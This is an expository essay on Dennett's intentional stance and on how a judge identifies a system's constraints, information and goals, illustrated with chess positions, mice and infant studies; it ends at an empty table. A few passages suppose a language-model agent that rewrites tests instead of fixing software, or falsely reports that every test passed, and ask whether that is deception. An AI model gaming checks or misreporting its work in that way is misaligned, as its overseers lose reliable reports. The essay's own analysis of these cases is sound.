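# What counts as intentionality in a system: constraints, information about the state of affairs, and goals

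## Intentionality and the three ways of predicting a system

Intentionality is the philosophical term for aboutness, the way a belief that the shop is shut is about the shop. People easily ascribe such states to one another, but it is harder to say whether machines have them. Suppose a program is told to make a piece of software pass its tests, and it rewrites the tests instead of fixing the software. It behaves as if it wanted a pass and knew that the tests stood in the way, but it is unclear whether it wants or knows anything. Daniel Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971) proposes judging such cases from the outside, by whether we can predict what the system will do by treating it as a rational agent with goals and information about its situation. If we can, Dennett counts it as an intentional system. Philosophers still disagree about how much this classification establishes.

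### Aboutness

Medieval scholastics coined the term "intentionality" from the Latin *intendo*, to point or aim at. The philosopher and psychologist Franz Brentano revived it in a passage published in 1874. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* extracts three theses from that passage. The first is that mental states such as loving, judging and desiring point at something other than themselves. The second is that what they point at has "intentional inexistence", a phrase scholars still argue over, which on one reading means that the object need not exist. The third is that all mental states, and only mental states, have intentionality.

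A belief can be about something that does not exist. Cleopatra can kiss Caesar only if there is a Caesar, but people have believed in Poseidon and children believe in Santa Claus. Dennett and Haugeland (1987) observe in *Intentionality* that these are different beliefs, even though neither has an existing object. Aboutness also depends on how the object is described. If a man is sitting next to Jones, and Jones happens to be the Mad Strangler, then he is sitting next to the Mad Strangler whatever he thinks. But if he hopes that Jones will marry his sister, it does not follow that he hopes the Mad Strangler will. Anyone predicting behaviour relies on this distinction. The man will probably invite Jones to dinner because he acts on how he takes things to be, so the prediction comes out right partly because he is mistaken about Jones.

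Sentences are about things too, which is a problem for Brentano's claim that only minds have aboutness. The usual reply is that sentences get their aboutness from the people who use them. A written sentence about Napoleon's exile is about Napoleon because people who have heard of him use it to talk about him. Philosophers call this derived intentionality, and it seems natural to say that machines have it too. In 1987, Dennett and Haugeland imagined an encyclopedia loaded into a computer that answers typed questions. Naive users might think they were talking to someone. On the usual view they would be wrong, since the answers get their meaning from the people who built the device and use it. Dennett and Haugeland grant that this line of thought is persuasive, but add that it is "not really an argument".

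### Intending, consciousness and intelligence

Intending to do something is one of many mental states that have intentionality, and it has a special role in bringing about action. Beliefs, fears and hatreds also have intentionality, but they aren't intentions. English speakers tend to hear "on purpose" in the word "intentionality", and Dennett capitalised it throughout his 1971 paper to keep the two meanings apart. They are easy to confuse here because his criterion includes goals as well as information.

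Goals and information both have aboutness, but a mismatch with the world means that information is wrong, whereas it means that a goal has not been met. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells an example of Elizabeth Anscombe's in which a shopper carries a list round a shop and a detective writes down what the shopper buys. The shopper's list is like a goal, so if the contents of the bag don't match it, the shopper has made a mistake. The detective's list is like information, so if it doesn't match the bag, the detective has to correct the list.

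Consciousness is harder to leave out of a discussion of intentionality. In the sense that causes the most difficulty, a state is conscious if there is something it is like to be in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consciousness and Intentionality* gives feeling pain and sensing colours as common examples. Most philosophers think that explaining how states can be about things would not by itself explain this kind of consciousness. Dennett sets the question aside, noting that people treat a chess computer as an intentional system without first settling what it is made of, where it came from or whether it is aware of anything.

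Some philosophers tie intentionality more closely to consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* describes a theory on which conscious states constitute some intentional states, and the rest have some important connection to conscious ones. If a strong version of that theory is true, a machine without experience has no beliefs, however well anyone predicts it, and Dennett's criterion picks out things that merely behave like believers. "Conscious" also has a much weaker sense, which the philosopher Ned Block calls access consciousness. A state is conscious in this sense if its content is available for reasoning and for the control of action and speech. That comes close to what a judge looks for in asking what information a system has. So someone who calls a robot "conscious of the step in front of it" may mean little more than that the robot has information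 about the step available for these uses.

Intentionality is also distinct from intelligence. A printed sentence has derived aboutness but no intelligence, and a mouse is an intentional system on Dennett's account without being especially clever. Dennett does require rationality, but only in the thin sense that the system's design is optimal, or near enough to be useful, for certain goals under certain constraints. A machine can meet that condition in one narrow field and be useless everywhere else. Dennett saw this thinness as an advantage because, he argued, it is much easier to decide whether a machine can be an intentional system than whether it can really think.

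### The three stances

The criterion grew out of a comparison between ways of predicting things, which Dennett calls stances. Someone who looks at a tree in autumn and says that a certain branch will break when the snow comes is taking the *physical stance*. She bases her prediction on the state of the wood, the weight of the snow and what she knows of the laws of nature. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, calls it a dogma of the physical sciences that this method will always work in principle. In practice, something like a computer has too many physical variables for anyone to track. The physical stance is useful for predicting breakdowns, however. Someone who knows that a machine is full of flood water can predict that it will do nothing, which nobody could have predicted from its manual.

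Setting an alarm clock calls for the *design stance*. Almost anyone can tell when the clock will ring by glancing at the dial, without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it or whether the works are brass or silicon. The prediction assumes that the clock is designed to ring at the set time and that its parts will work as designed. The same stance applies to living things, as when we predict that heavy pruning will make a shrub grow denser. It also applies at several levels of detail, since one can consider the gears instead of the dial and still ignore what the gears are made of. However, the design stance does not let us predict malfunctions. Dennett says that predicting what the clock will do when someone pumps it full of liquid helium requires returning to the physical stance. He allows one exception, for products designed to fail after a certain time, because their failure is,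 in a sense, part of their proper functioning.

A mouse can see a cat waiting at the hole on the left and a piece of cheese at the hole on the right. People readily predict that it will go right, though hardly any of them know how a mouse's brain works or what training this mouse has had. They assume that the mouse has the information that there is a cat to the left and cheese to the right, that it has the goals of eating and staying alive, and that it will do what makes sense on that basis. This is the *intentional stance*. It requires almost no knowledge of the animal's insides, which also makes its predictions more vulnerable to failure. A mouse with a crippled leg may never reach the cheese, which is the same sort of failure that defeats a prediction about the clock. But the prediction may also fail for a healthy mouse, if some quirk in the design of mice makes them freeze or run the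 wrong way in just this arrangement of cat and cheese. Dennett concedes that failures of this second kind are in principle unpredictable from the intentional stance. Assuming that the system will do the sensible thing gives the predictor no way to work out when it won't.

From the branch to the clock to the mouse, the predictor needs to know less about the system's internal workings but has to assume more. Dennett treats the choice between the stances as pragmatic, so none of them is the single correct description. The same person can, without contradiction, take the intentional stance towards a computer as its opponent, the design stance when redesigning it and the physical stance when repairing it. On his view, a system can be a mechanism and still be a proper target of the intentional stance, as a mouse presumably is. A better objection is that the intentional stance may add nothing to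 the prediction. Someone could say that an alarm clock wants to wake its owner at seven and believes that it is nearly seven, but they would predict nothing that they couldn't already work out from the dial. Dennett expects the stance to be useful where there is reason to think the system is well designed for some end, and where prediction from the design or the physics looks impractical.

### The criterion

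A system is intentional if someone can predict its behaviour by asking what it would be most rational for it to do, given its goals, the constraints it acts under, and its information, true or false, about the present state of affairs. Stephen Stich's *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) gives a shorter version, on which any object qualifies if we can usefully predict it by assuming that it will behave rationally. The alarm clock doesn't qualify, because that assumption isn't useful for predicting what it will do.

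Dennett's claims for the criterion grew stronger over time. In 1971 he said the definition requires only that ascribing beliefs and desires to a system helps predict its behaviour, not that the system really has them. One could call what is ascribed "Intentional whatnots" and the predictions would be the same. Ten years later, in *True Believers*, he held that any system whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously" predictable in this way is a believer in the fullest sense of the word. He admitted in the same essay that the position had won few converts and attracted many supposed counterexamples.

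Nobody has written down the mouse's goals, constraints and information, so before trusting the criterion's result, the judge needs a way to identify them without simply inferring them from the behaviour she is supposed to predict. She also needs a reason to think that repeated successful predictions show something about the mouse, not just about what she finds convenient. An argument that convinces her about mice and people might still fail for artificial systems, whose goals, if they have any, came from somebody else.

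### Language models and agents

The artificial systems now most in question are language models. A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next fragment. A computer tunes the function's adjustable numbers, called weights, on an enormous body of text until the function is good at this task. To produce a reply, a program picks a likely fragment, adds it to the text and runs the function again. Developers also fine-tune the model by adjusting the weights further, using examples of good answers and scores for the model's own attempts, so that it tends to follow instructions rather than just continue the text. The input text, called the prompt, affects the output but doesn't change the weights. In computing the output, the function produces many intermediate numbers, called activations, which researchers can record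 and alter. A language-model agent is a program that runs such a model repeatedly to carry out a task. The program puts the task into the prompt along with a list of tools, such as a code editor or a web browser. When the model's output contains a command, the program carries it out, appends the result to the prompt and runs the model again, until the task is finished or someone stops it.

In principle, all three stances can be applied to an agent like this. The physical stance is the right one when a server is overheating. The design stance is less useful than it is for a clock, because developers know the training procedure and what they hoped to get from it, but they did not write the rules that the trained weights embody. Dennett thought in 1971 that the best chess computers were already too complex for even their designers to predict this way. The remaining option is the intentional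 stance, which here means treating the agent as wanting the tests to pass and checking how well that predicts its behavior.

The goal an operator ascribes to the agent affects how they supervise it. An operator who thinks the goal is to repair the software will leave the agent alone with the test files, while one who thinks the goal is a passing result will lock them. Both will predict the same behaviour as long as repairing the software is the easiest way to pass the tests, so they can't tell which goal the agent has from a long record of good conduct in those cases. Dennett warned from the start that treating a computer as an intentional system is not the same as the attitude we take towards a creature we consider conscious, though some people would also like the ascription of goals to settle whether such a system has moral status.

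Claims about AI deception depend most directly on whether the system counts as having intentionality. Suppose the agent reports that every test passed when several had failed. Calling the report deceptive means claiming that the agent had the information that the tests had failed, and that it had a goal which the reader's false belief would serve. If either condition is missing, the report is an error, like a false reading from a broken gauge. Deceptive reports should cluster where a false belief would help the agent reach a goal, whereas errors should occur whether or not they help.

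## Identifying a system's constraints, information and goals

Someone has to decide what counts as the agent's information before they can say what it knew about its failed tests, and they have to identify its goals and constraints too. Dennett's example was a chess-playing computer. Its opponent applies the criterion by asking, in Dennett's words, "What is the most rational thing for the computer to do", given the computer's goals, constraints and information, and predicts that it will make that move.

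*Goals* are the outcomes that the judge takes the machine's play to promote, with their relative weights. In chess these include checkmate, winning pieces and defence. *Constraints* are the conditions within which the machine must choose. Dennett's examples are the rules and the starting position. *Information* is what the machine takes to be the case now, whether or not it is true. This includes where the pieces stand and may include facts about the opponent. Dennett says his prediction of the machine's play might depend on whether it has the information that he can't see four moves ahead, or that he has a weakness for exchanging knights and bishops. A machine with that information could sensibly set a trap that would be a waste of time against a stronger player.

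### One chess position

Suppose White has a king on g1 and a rook on e1, and Black has a king on g8 behind pawns on f7, g7 and h7. (The letter gives the column, counting from White's left, and the number gives the row, counting from White's side.) The machine is playing White and has the next move. If it wants to win, follows the ordinary rules and has the position right, it should move the rook up the empty column to e8. There the rook attacks the king and the squares on either side of it. Black's own pawns block the king's way forward, and no black piece can capture the rook or get in between, so this is checkmate. The machine's goal, the rules and its information about the position together determine which of White's 17 legal moves it should make.

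Now suppose a new rule limits rooks to three squares a move, and the machine knows about it. The rook would need three moves to reach e8, giving Black two moves to push a pawn and open an escape route. The judge has to drop her prediction, and no other move is clearly best. Dennett expects such cases sometimes, because the goals and information a judge starts from may not determine a single best move.

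Now suppose the ordinary rule applies again, but the machine wrongly represents a black rook on d8. Moving White's rook to e8 is still legal and still gives mate. But according to the machine's information, Black would capture the rook, leaving White with a bare king against a rook and three pawns. The judge should therefore predict that the machine will not play the winning move. A spectator who can see the real board but doesn't know about the error will wrongly expect mate.

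In the third change, the machine has correct information but its goal is to avoid giving mate, as a program's might be if its job were to keep a beginner playing. It will avoid rook to e8 because the move is mate, and the judge can't say which of the other sixteen moves it will choose. She has to distinguish this goal from the goal of avoiding being mated itself. A machine with only that goal would still do well to play rook to e8, since mate wins the game. Seeing it give mate would therefore not tell her whether its goal was to win or only to avoid losing.

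Each change makes the machine avoid e8, so we can't tell from one refusal which change is responsible. If the white rook started on e5 instead, it would be only three squares from e8, so the machine limited by the three-square rule would give mate and the other two would still refuse. In a position where even a black rook on d8 couldn't prevent mate, the misinformed machine would give mate and the one that doesn't want to win would not.

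### Filling in the constraints

A judge can usually find the constraints without studying the system, by reading the rule book or looking at the walls of the maze. The social theorist Jon Elster's *Nuts and Bolts for the Social Sciences* describes human choice in a similar way, as two filters applied to every action that is abstractly possible. The first filter consists of physical, economic, legal and psychological constraints, and the actions that remain form the person's opportunity set. The second is the mechanism, such as rational choice, that picks one action from that set. In the chess position, the first filter leaves 17 moves and the second leaves one.

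Elster's constraints cover more than Dennett's, because *Constraints* (Elster, 2015) defines what an agent "could do" by its abilities as well as its opportunities. A chess computer's abilities would include how far ahead it can search before its time runs out. Counting search depth as a constraint will improve predictions about a weak machine, but the judge needs to measure it separately from the moves she is trying to explain. If she infers the limit from the machine's bad moves, she will excuse every blunder as the best it could do, and no move could be evidence against her interpretation. She also can't assume that goals stay fixed when she changes a constraint. *Explaining Social Behavior* cautions that desires and opportunities are not always independent. For example, a person who can't afford a house may stop wanting one.

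Rules add a further complication because they forbid things without always preventing them. Dennett imagines a population of poor chess players whose games contain, on average, three illegal moves that neither side notices. He thinks that concluding they are playing a different game, one that permits three illegal moves, would confuse "the norm they follow with what gets by in their world". If an opponent did notice an illegal move, the offender would have no rule to appeal to. So a judge can't find the rules just by listing the moves the players make. She also can't rely on the rules alone to predict what will happen on the board, because the players sometimes break them.

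### Filling in the information

In *True Believers*, Dennett says that a judge working out what a system believes should ascribe all the truths that are relevant to the system's interests and that its experience so far has made available. Someone in a crowded room could work out the ratio of people wearing spectacles to people wearing trousers, but they normally have no interest in it and so form no belief about it. In the version of the rule that Stich quotes in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, the judge should consider the system's perceptual capacities, epistemic needs and biography. For a chess machine, this means asking how it learns where the pieces are, what information it needs to choose a move, and what has happened in the game so far.

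Dennett concedes that his rule ascribes too many beliefs, since people forget even important things, and that it leaves out false ones. He thinks a false belief needs a special explanation, which will consist mainly of true beliefs. For example, a man may believe something false because he believes, truly, that Jones told him so, that Jones is pretty clever and that Jones did not mean to deceive him. Similarly, a judge who says that the machine represents a rook on d8 when there is none needs to explain how the error arose. The camera that reads the board may have registered a shadow as a piece, or the program may have failed to delete a rook that White had captured.

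It is better to write down what information a machine has before it moves, because otherwise it is too easy to blame a failed prediction on a false belief. Dennett observes that when somebody does something unexpected, people first suppose that he didn't hear, doesn't know English, or cares about something more than they had thought, and only then question his rationality. These guesses are often good, but a judge who is free to make them afterwards can explain any move.

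The judge should predict from the system's information even when she knows that information is wrong. Dennett illustrates this with a man trained with rewards to press the button under the longer of two pictures. The experimenter then shows him the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make one of two equal lines look longer. If the training had tied his response to the actual lengths, the illusion would have no effect on him. Dennett thinks we can reliably predict that he will press the button under the line that looks longer.

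Saying what it takes for a system to have a piece of information is harder. Dennett's example is a sheik who owns the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* but knows no English. He possesses the information in it in a sense, but he can't use it to decide anything. Dennett says a chess computer must possess its information in a stronger sense, which he calls *epistemic possession*. It must have the information in a form it can use to choose a move.

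A computer can store information without possessing it in this sense. Suppose a chess program keeps two records of the board, one for drawing it on the screen and one for working out moves. The display record correctly shows d8 as empty, but the working record has a black rook there, so the machine will avoid e8. It has the truth about d8 only as the sheik has the contents of his encyclopedia. A judge with access to both records could confirm this by changing them one at a time. Changing the display record would not affect the machine's moves, while correcting the working record should lead it to give mate.

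Dennett calls epistemic possession "an analogue of belief", so saying that a machine possesses information in this sense doesn't explain what its beliefs are. Such possession already has the aboutness that needed explaining. He says the judge has to specify the machine's goals in the same kind of terms. Answering his question can help us predict what the machine will do, but it doesn't let us translate talk of beliefs and goals into talk of files and circuits.

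### Filling in the goals

A goal is an outcome, and the judge shouldn't confuse it with the movements that usually bring it about. Dennett describes a mouse that has learned to take exactly four steps forward and press a bar with its nose for food. Suppose the experimenter moves the bar an inch further away. Under a law connecting the stimulus to those movements, the mouse would jab its nose into empty air. But anyone who thinks the mouse wants the food, and expects to get it by pressing the bar, will predict a fifth step.

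Dennett's rule for living things is to ascribe the desires the system ought to have, given its biological needs and the most practicable ways of meeting them. *True Believers* lists the most basic human desires as survival, absence of pain, food, comfort, procreation and entertainment. Other desires are for means to these ends. Citing a basic desire usually ends the question "Why?", because nobody needs a further reason for wanting to be comfortable. The judge needs a special explanation before ascribing strange or self-destructive desires, just as with false beliefs. This rule doesn't help much with a chess computer, which has no biological needs. Its goals come from the game, but the game doesn't determine how much material it should sacrifice for an attack, so the judge has to find that out in some other way.

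Some systems can say what they want. Dennett points out that nobody could ascribe a desire for a two-egg mushroom omelette, French bread and half a bottle of lightly chilled white Burgundy to a creature that couldn't ask for them. He thinks a sincere declaration is the best evidence a judge can have of what somebody wants, but putting a desire into words can also make it more exact than it was. He imagines a customer who orders baked beans and is asked how many. The customer presumably had no number in mind, but after naming one, he may acquire an interest in getting exactly that many.

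A judge who knows the other components can also infer a goal from behaviour. The developmental psychologist György Gergely argues that one-year-olds can work out any one of three elements (the action, the goal and the situational constraints) from the other two. His paper *What should a robot learn from an infant?* describes an experiment in which twelve-month-olds watched an animated small circle jump over a rectangle to reach a large circle. After the experimenters removed the rectangle, the infants looked longer when the small circle made the same jump than when it took a new, straight path. Infants generally look longer at things they don't expect, so they seem to have expected the circle to take the shortest available route.

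The experimenters ran a control to check whether the infants simply found the jump more interesting to watch. They showed other infants the same jump with the rectangle behind the small circle, where it blocked nothing. These infants later looked equally long at the jump and the straight path. In another experiment, a large ball followed a small one towards a gap, but was too big to fit through and went round before leaving the screen. Gergely argues that the infants inferred from the detour that the large ball was chasing the small one. This inference depends on the obstacles, because without them a ball taking the long way round might be chasing something or just wandering.

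### Whether the system must know its constraints

The circle in Gergely's first experiment presumably has no information about the rectangle, yet the infants could predict the circle's path. This raises the question of whether Dennett's criterion requires the system to know its constraints, or only the predictor. His wording favours requiring it only of the predictor. He makes rationality relative to the system's goals and constraints, and prediction relative to the information the system has. The constraints are facts about the game, and he doesn't say that the computer must possess them. Requiring the system to know its constraints would be a stronger demand, because its information would have to include the rules.

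In *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, Csibra and Gergely (1998) describe how prediction can work without that knowledge. Adults who watch the animation tend to say that the small circle wants to reach the large one and thinks the rectangle is impenetrable. Csibra and Gergely argue that an infant can make the same prediction by relating the circle's movement to the real obstacle and the future outcome, without ascribing thoughts to the circle. They acknowledge that their experiments can't show that infants ascribe no thoughts to it, but for Dennett's criterion it is enough that the prediction doesn't require them to.

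This method fails when the system is wrong about its situation. Suppose a clean sheet of glass stands between a mouse and some cheese, and the mouse has never encountered glass. If the judge treats the glass as a constraint and asks what would be most rational, she will predict that the mouse goes round it, but the mouse will run into it. To predict that, she has to work out what the mouse would do if the glass weren't there, and then use the glass to work out where the mouse will stop. Csibra and Gergely think that children start ascribing beliefs to deal with such cases. Children can then still assume that the action is rational, but relative to a situation that exists only in the agent's mind.

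A chess computer can also be wrong about its constraints. Suppose that in the original position it believes there is an undefended black pawn on e5, when the square is actually empty. It will conclude that its rook can't move past e5 and that the best move is to capture the pawn. The judge should predict that it will move its rook to e5.

Systems can also stay within constraints they have no information about. For example, two chess programs might both have a record of making no illegal moves. The first works out which moves are legal and chooses among them. The second ranks every way of moving a piece from one square to another, legal or not, and sends its top-ranked move to an interface. If the move is illegal, the interface rejects it and the program sends the next one. The opponent sees only the accepted moves, so both programs seem to have information about the rules. Switching off the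 interface's check would tell them apart. The first program would still make only legal moves, while the second might use a rook on e1 to take the king on g8, although a rook can't legally move between those squares.

The result depends on what the judge counts as the system. The second program and its interface together use the rules to settle on a move, so she might reasonably say that the combination has information about the rules. But the test is about the program alone. Even then, an illegal move doesn't prove that the program lacks the information, because it may be able to identify illegal moves and still make them when nothing stops it. To find out, the judge can make any illegal move lose the game. A program that has the goal of winning and can identify illegal moves should then stop making them immediately, whereas one that can't identify them will have to learn from its losses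 which moves are illegal.

A program that plays chess well probably has some information about the rules, because they determine what the opponent can do. Rook to e8 is mate only because Black has no legal reply that saves the king. The second program might have learned from earlier games that a rook on the back row tends to win. But it would then play rook to e8 even with a real black rook on d8. If it reliably distinguishes mates from near misses like this one, it must be sensitive to which replies are legal, even if it never applies that information to its own moves.

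However, a system can know the rules without knowing everything that follows from them. *Belief and Incompleteness* begins with a conversation between two chess programs. The second says it knows the rules, and the first replies that it must therefore know whether White can force a win from the start. The second agrees, and they conclude that there is no reason to play. The rules do determine whether White can force a win, but no foreseeable computer could search the whole game to find out. A sensible version of the stronger demand would require only that the system can apply the rules to the moves it is considering.

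Dennett's later descriptions of the method don't list constraints separately. In *True Believers*, Dennett tells the predictor to work out what beliefs the system ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, then what desires it ought to have, and then to expect it to pursue its goals in the light of its beliefs. *Intentional Systems Theory* (Dennett, 2007), a handbook article, also uses beliefs and desires. Constraints still appear, as when *True Believers* mentions the "legal and hence available moves" in a chess game, but the predictor now has to treat them mostly as things the system believes.

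For people this usually makes no difference, because most of their beliefs about their surroundings are true. It also helps with the mouse and the glass, since the predictor will naturally ask what the mouse believes is in front of it. But it makes the second chess program harder to describe, because a belief that rooks move in straight lines would fit every move the opponent sees. If the judge lists constraints separately, she can instead say that the interface keeps the moves legal, and ask what the program would do without it. So it seems best to list both the actual constraints and the system's information about them, at least where the two might differ.

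### A creature on another planet

Chess has a rule book and an agreed goal, so the hardest part of the judge's work is already done. To show how the method could work without them, Dennett imagines travelling to a distant planet and finding things that move, multiply, decay and apparently react to events, but may otherwise be nothing like human beings. If we have reason to think that natural selection shaped them, they should respond to the more common events in their environment in ways that help them survive and reproduce.

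The observer starts with the creatures' needs, identifying what is dangerous and what is helpful to beings with their constitution rather than ours. She estimates which goals would serve those needs and how much weight each would have. She then asks what information about the environment would be useful in pursuing those goals, and what actions would be appropriate in the circumstances. She can then ascribe beliefs and desires and start predicting behavior, though she may have to revise all of it later.

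Suppose sunlight cracks the creatures' shells, and they feed on a crust that grows on open rock. They need both food and shade, and how much risk they should take for food depends on how quickly they starve and how quickly their shells crack. They would benefit from detecting light and keeping track of the nearest shelter. Before seeing any of them feed, the observer can therefore predict that they will come out to feed when a thick cloud passes over and go back when it clears, and that a starving creature will stay out longer than a well-fed one.

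This helps with a circularity in ascribing beliefs and desires, which Dennett illustrates with a man standing under a tree. His standing there is evidence that he believes it is raining only if he wants to stay dry, and evidence that he wants to stay dry only if he believes the tree will shelter him. Asking him doesn't solve the problem, because his answer is evidence only if he wants to tell the truth. Dennett accepts that beliefs and desires depend on each other in this way, but he thinks the ascriptions are anchored by a creature's demonstrable needs, the regularities in its behaviour and the assumption that selection has designed it well. The assumption about selection is the most doubtful of these, since selection could leave a creature helpless in a situation its ancestors rarely met.

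Dennett accepts that the observer is engaged in a sort of anthropomorphism, but he calls it "conceptually innocent" because she doesn't have to suppose that the aliens share any human hopes or pleasures, or that they eat, sleep or run. She applies only the ideas of rationality, perception and action to them, and their perception might work by radar or cosmic radiation.

The procedure is harder to apply to machines, which may have no need to survive. A designer's purpose can replace biological needs when the designer wrote the rules the machine follows, but a trained system may not have acquired the goals its developers wanted. *grokking the intentional stance*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes the argument that a model of such a system's beliefs and goals will need extra assumptions about its cognitive architecture and inductive biases (the kinds of pattern it tends to learn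 from training) to stay accurate in unfamiliar situations. Dennett's observer did not need these assumptions because she was relying on natural selection.

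## Deriving a prediction from the three components

To predict what a system will do from its constraints, information and goals, a judge must also assume that it will do what is best for its goals given its information and constraints. This is the *rationality assumption*. The mouse between the cat and the cheese wants to eat and to stay alive, and it has seen what is at each hole, but these facts alone don't rule out its walking up to the cat. Dennett argues that without the rationality assumption, the mouse might respond to its beliefs by doing "something utterly stupid", and a judge who can't exclude that has "no predictive power at all".

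### From the cat to the cheese

The judge starts with the mouse's belief that there is a cat to the left and its desire to avoid the cat. To connect these with a choice of direction, Dennett adds a second belief, that if there is a cat to the left, the mouse had better not go left. From the two beliefs, the mouse has to infer that it had better not go left. This inference, from "if A, then B" and "A" to "B", is called *modus ponens*. The cheese gives the mouse a reason to go right. Under the rationality assumption, the mouse both draws the inference and acts on its conclusion.

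Because it seems odd to credit a mouse with logic, Dennett lets the judge replace beliefs with rules. She can say that the mouse believes the conditional and follows modus ponens, or she can drop the conditional and say that the mouse follows a narrower rule, straight from "cat to the left" to "don't go left". Both descriptions predict that it will go right. But she can't turn all the rules into beliefs. If she replaced modus ponens with a belief that B is true whenever A is true and A implies B, the mouse would need a rule for applying that belief. Turning this new rule into a belief would create the same need again, without end. So the mouse must follow at least one rule that isn't among its beliefs. Dennett takes this argument from Lewis Carroll.

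The choice of description matters once the mouse learns something new. Suppose it learns that if a bell rings on one side, there is a cat on that side. A mouse that follows modus ponens can infer from the bell that a cat is there, and so should avoid the bell. A mouse with only the narrow rule about cats would need another rule to make that inference.

### When the mouse goes left

If the mouse goes left, the judge has to revise one of her assumptions. She gives up the assumption that the mouse is rational last, as we do when a person surprises us, but Dennett doesn't say whether to revise the information or the weights of the goals first. It makes sense to start with the information, because she can often check it without relying on the choice she is trying to explain, for instance by finding out whether the light was on or whether something blocked the mouse's view of the cat.

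In this arrangement, changing how much weight the mouse gives each goal wouldn't explain a move to the left. The hole on the right serves both goals, eating and staying alive, so the mouse should go right however much it cares about each. The judge would have to add another goal, such as reaching a litter of young in the hole on the left. Weights would matter if the cat and the cheese were on the same side, because a starving mouse might take a risk that a well-fed one wouldn't.

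If neither kind of revision works, the judge has to weaken the rationality assumption. Dennett imagines a creature that follows modus ponens on some subjects and not on others. Suppose the mouse draws the right conclusion about cats but not about owls. The judge can no longer credit it with the general rule, so she ascribes a separate rule for each subject on which it makes the inference. She can't use these rules to predict how the mouse will respond to a snake. As she finds more exceptions, she relies less on what would be sensible and more on what she has learned about how this mouse works, until she is predicting from the design stance. Dennett compares this to an asylum attendant managing a patient who obsessively does the opposite of what people suggest. The attendant exploits a known pattern of responses rather than giving him reasons.

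### People who reason badly

Stich thinks that when someone makes a mistake, people often suspect bad reasoning first. In *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, he imagines buying lemonade from a neighbourhood boy who gives him the wrong change. He supposes that the boy isn't very good at sums yet, not that he believes quarters are worth 23 cents or wants to cheat him out of two cents. Similarly, an astronaut might send his craft into a spin because he made a slip in a calculation or forgot to allow for an asteroid that he could see through the window. These ordinary explanations ascribe beliefs to someone who has reasoned badly. But on Stich's reading, a Dennettian intentional system is ideally rational and believes everything that follows from its beliefs, so he objects that it "simply makes no sense" to ascribe a failure of inference to such a system.

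Stich thinks people tolerate some failures of reasoning but not others. He describes an engineer, Oscar, who didn't halt an operation that led to an explosion, although his data logically entailed an equation that any competent engineer would recognise as a warning. Oscar's defence is that nobody could have known this, because the theorem needed to derive the equation was proved six months after the accident. Otto, a lesser employee, had to order an evacuation if a red light flashed. If he noticed the light and remembered his instructions, he can't excuse himself by saying that he didn't think of evacuating anyone. People would look for a hidden motive or a missing belief instead. Since we can imagine failing as Oscar did but not as Otto says he did, Stich concludes that we measure others against ourselves rather than against an ideal.

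Dennett granted in 1971 that every actual system is imperfectly rational, and that experience may show where it falls short. But he resisted building a permitted level of error into the theory of belief, which he compared to a chess rule allowing a few illegal moves. In a later paper that Stich quotes, he also accepts that people use what they have learned about one another to correct their predictions, but he insists that all this knowledge is "laid over a fundamental generative and normative framework".

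This reply works fairly well for the boy at the lemonade stand. Stich needs the rationality assumption to expect coins rather than buttons, in roughly the right amount, and he needs some knowledge of children's arithmetic to expect the amount to be slightly wrong. But the reply makes the method depend on experience with the system. A judge who meets an unfamiliar creature doesn't know which mistakes are normal for it, and comparing it with herself may not help.

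Psychologists have found that people make mistakes in very simple reasoning. In Peter Wason's selection task, the subject sees four cards showing A, B, 1 and 2, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The subject must test the rule that a card with an A on one side has a 1 on the other. Most people turn over the A but not the 2, although an A on the other side of the 2 would break the rule. Smithies, Lennon and Samuels, in *Delusions and Madmen*, argue that results like this refute only the view that believers must be perfectly rational, which hardly anyone holds. They say that, on every current theory in the field, people also reason well in a fairly wide range of cases.

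Smithies and colleagues reject even a minimal requirement of rationality, because they think we can conceive of whole communities of believers who would fail it. If they are right, something can have beliefs without being an intentional system by Dennett's criterion, since nobody could predict these believers' behaviour by asking what it would be rational for them to do.

### One action, several explanations

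The psychologist B. F. Skinner complained instead that explanations in terms of beliefs and desires fit the data too easily. Dennett compares the complaint to Molière's joke about a doctor who credits a sleeping powder with a sleep-inducing power. Dennett replies with a prediction that could turn out to be false: if he asked a thousand American mathematicians what seven times five is, more than nine hundred would say thirty-five. He allows for a few who mishear, slip up or refuse to cooperate. The prediction has content because Dennett says what the mathematicians know and want before anyone questions them. Skinner's complaint is much stronger against a judge who infers the beliefs and goals from the answers.

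Such a judge can always find a combination of beliefs and desires that fits, because the two produce action only together. Dennett's man under a tree may want to stay dry and believe that it is raining, or he may want shade and believe that the sun is too strong. Stich points out that natural selection can favour false beliefs, as when an animal falls ill once and then treats every similar food as poisonous. A judge who sees the animal refuse a harmless berry could say that it falsely believes the berry is poisonous, or that it correctly believes there is a small risk and cares far more about avoiding illness than about a meal. Both explain the refusal, and the judge can't choose between them by appealing to the animal's need for food and safety.

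*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) gives an example in which the possible goals are exact opposites. Alice is playing poker with Bob and has a full house, kings over tens. Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, so they will compare hands and the better hand will win the money. She may want the money and think Bob probably doesn't hold the tens. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and think his confidence means he does hold them. In either case, calling is rational given her estimate of Bob's hand.

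The judge could watch what Alice does when she knows that Bob's hand is weaker. If Alice wants money, she would call, and if she wants Bob to win, she would fold. But the judge can infer Alice's goal from her move only by assuming that Alice plays sensibly for whatever she wants. If Alice wanted Bob to win but reliably chose the worst way to bring that about, she would also call.

### When rationality is unknown

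Armstrong and Mindermann show that this problem remains even if an observer knows the agent's entire *policy*, π, which specifies what the agent does in every possible situation. The observer has to explain the policy with two components. The *reward function*, R, assigns each action in each situation a number for how much the agent values it. The *planner*, p, turns a reward function into a policy and contains all the agent's rationality and irrationality. An explanation fits if p(R) = π, meaning that the planner produces exactly the agent's policy when given that reward function.

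Any reward function can be made to fit the policy π, because a planner can ignore its input and always produce π. The paper builds three simple planner-reward pairs of this general kind. Suppose a mouse can choose between two holes, one of which always has a cat at it, and the mouse always goes to the other hole.

| Explanation | Value of going to the cat's hole | Value of going to the other hole | How the mouse chooses |
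|---|---|---|---|
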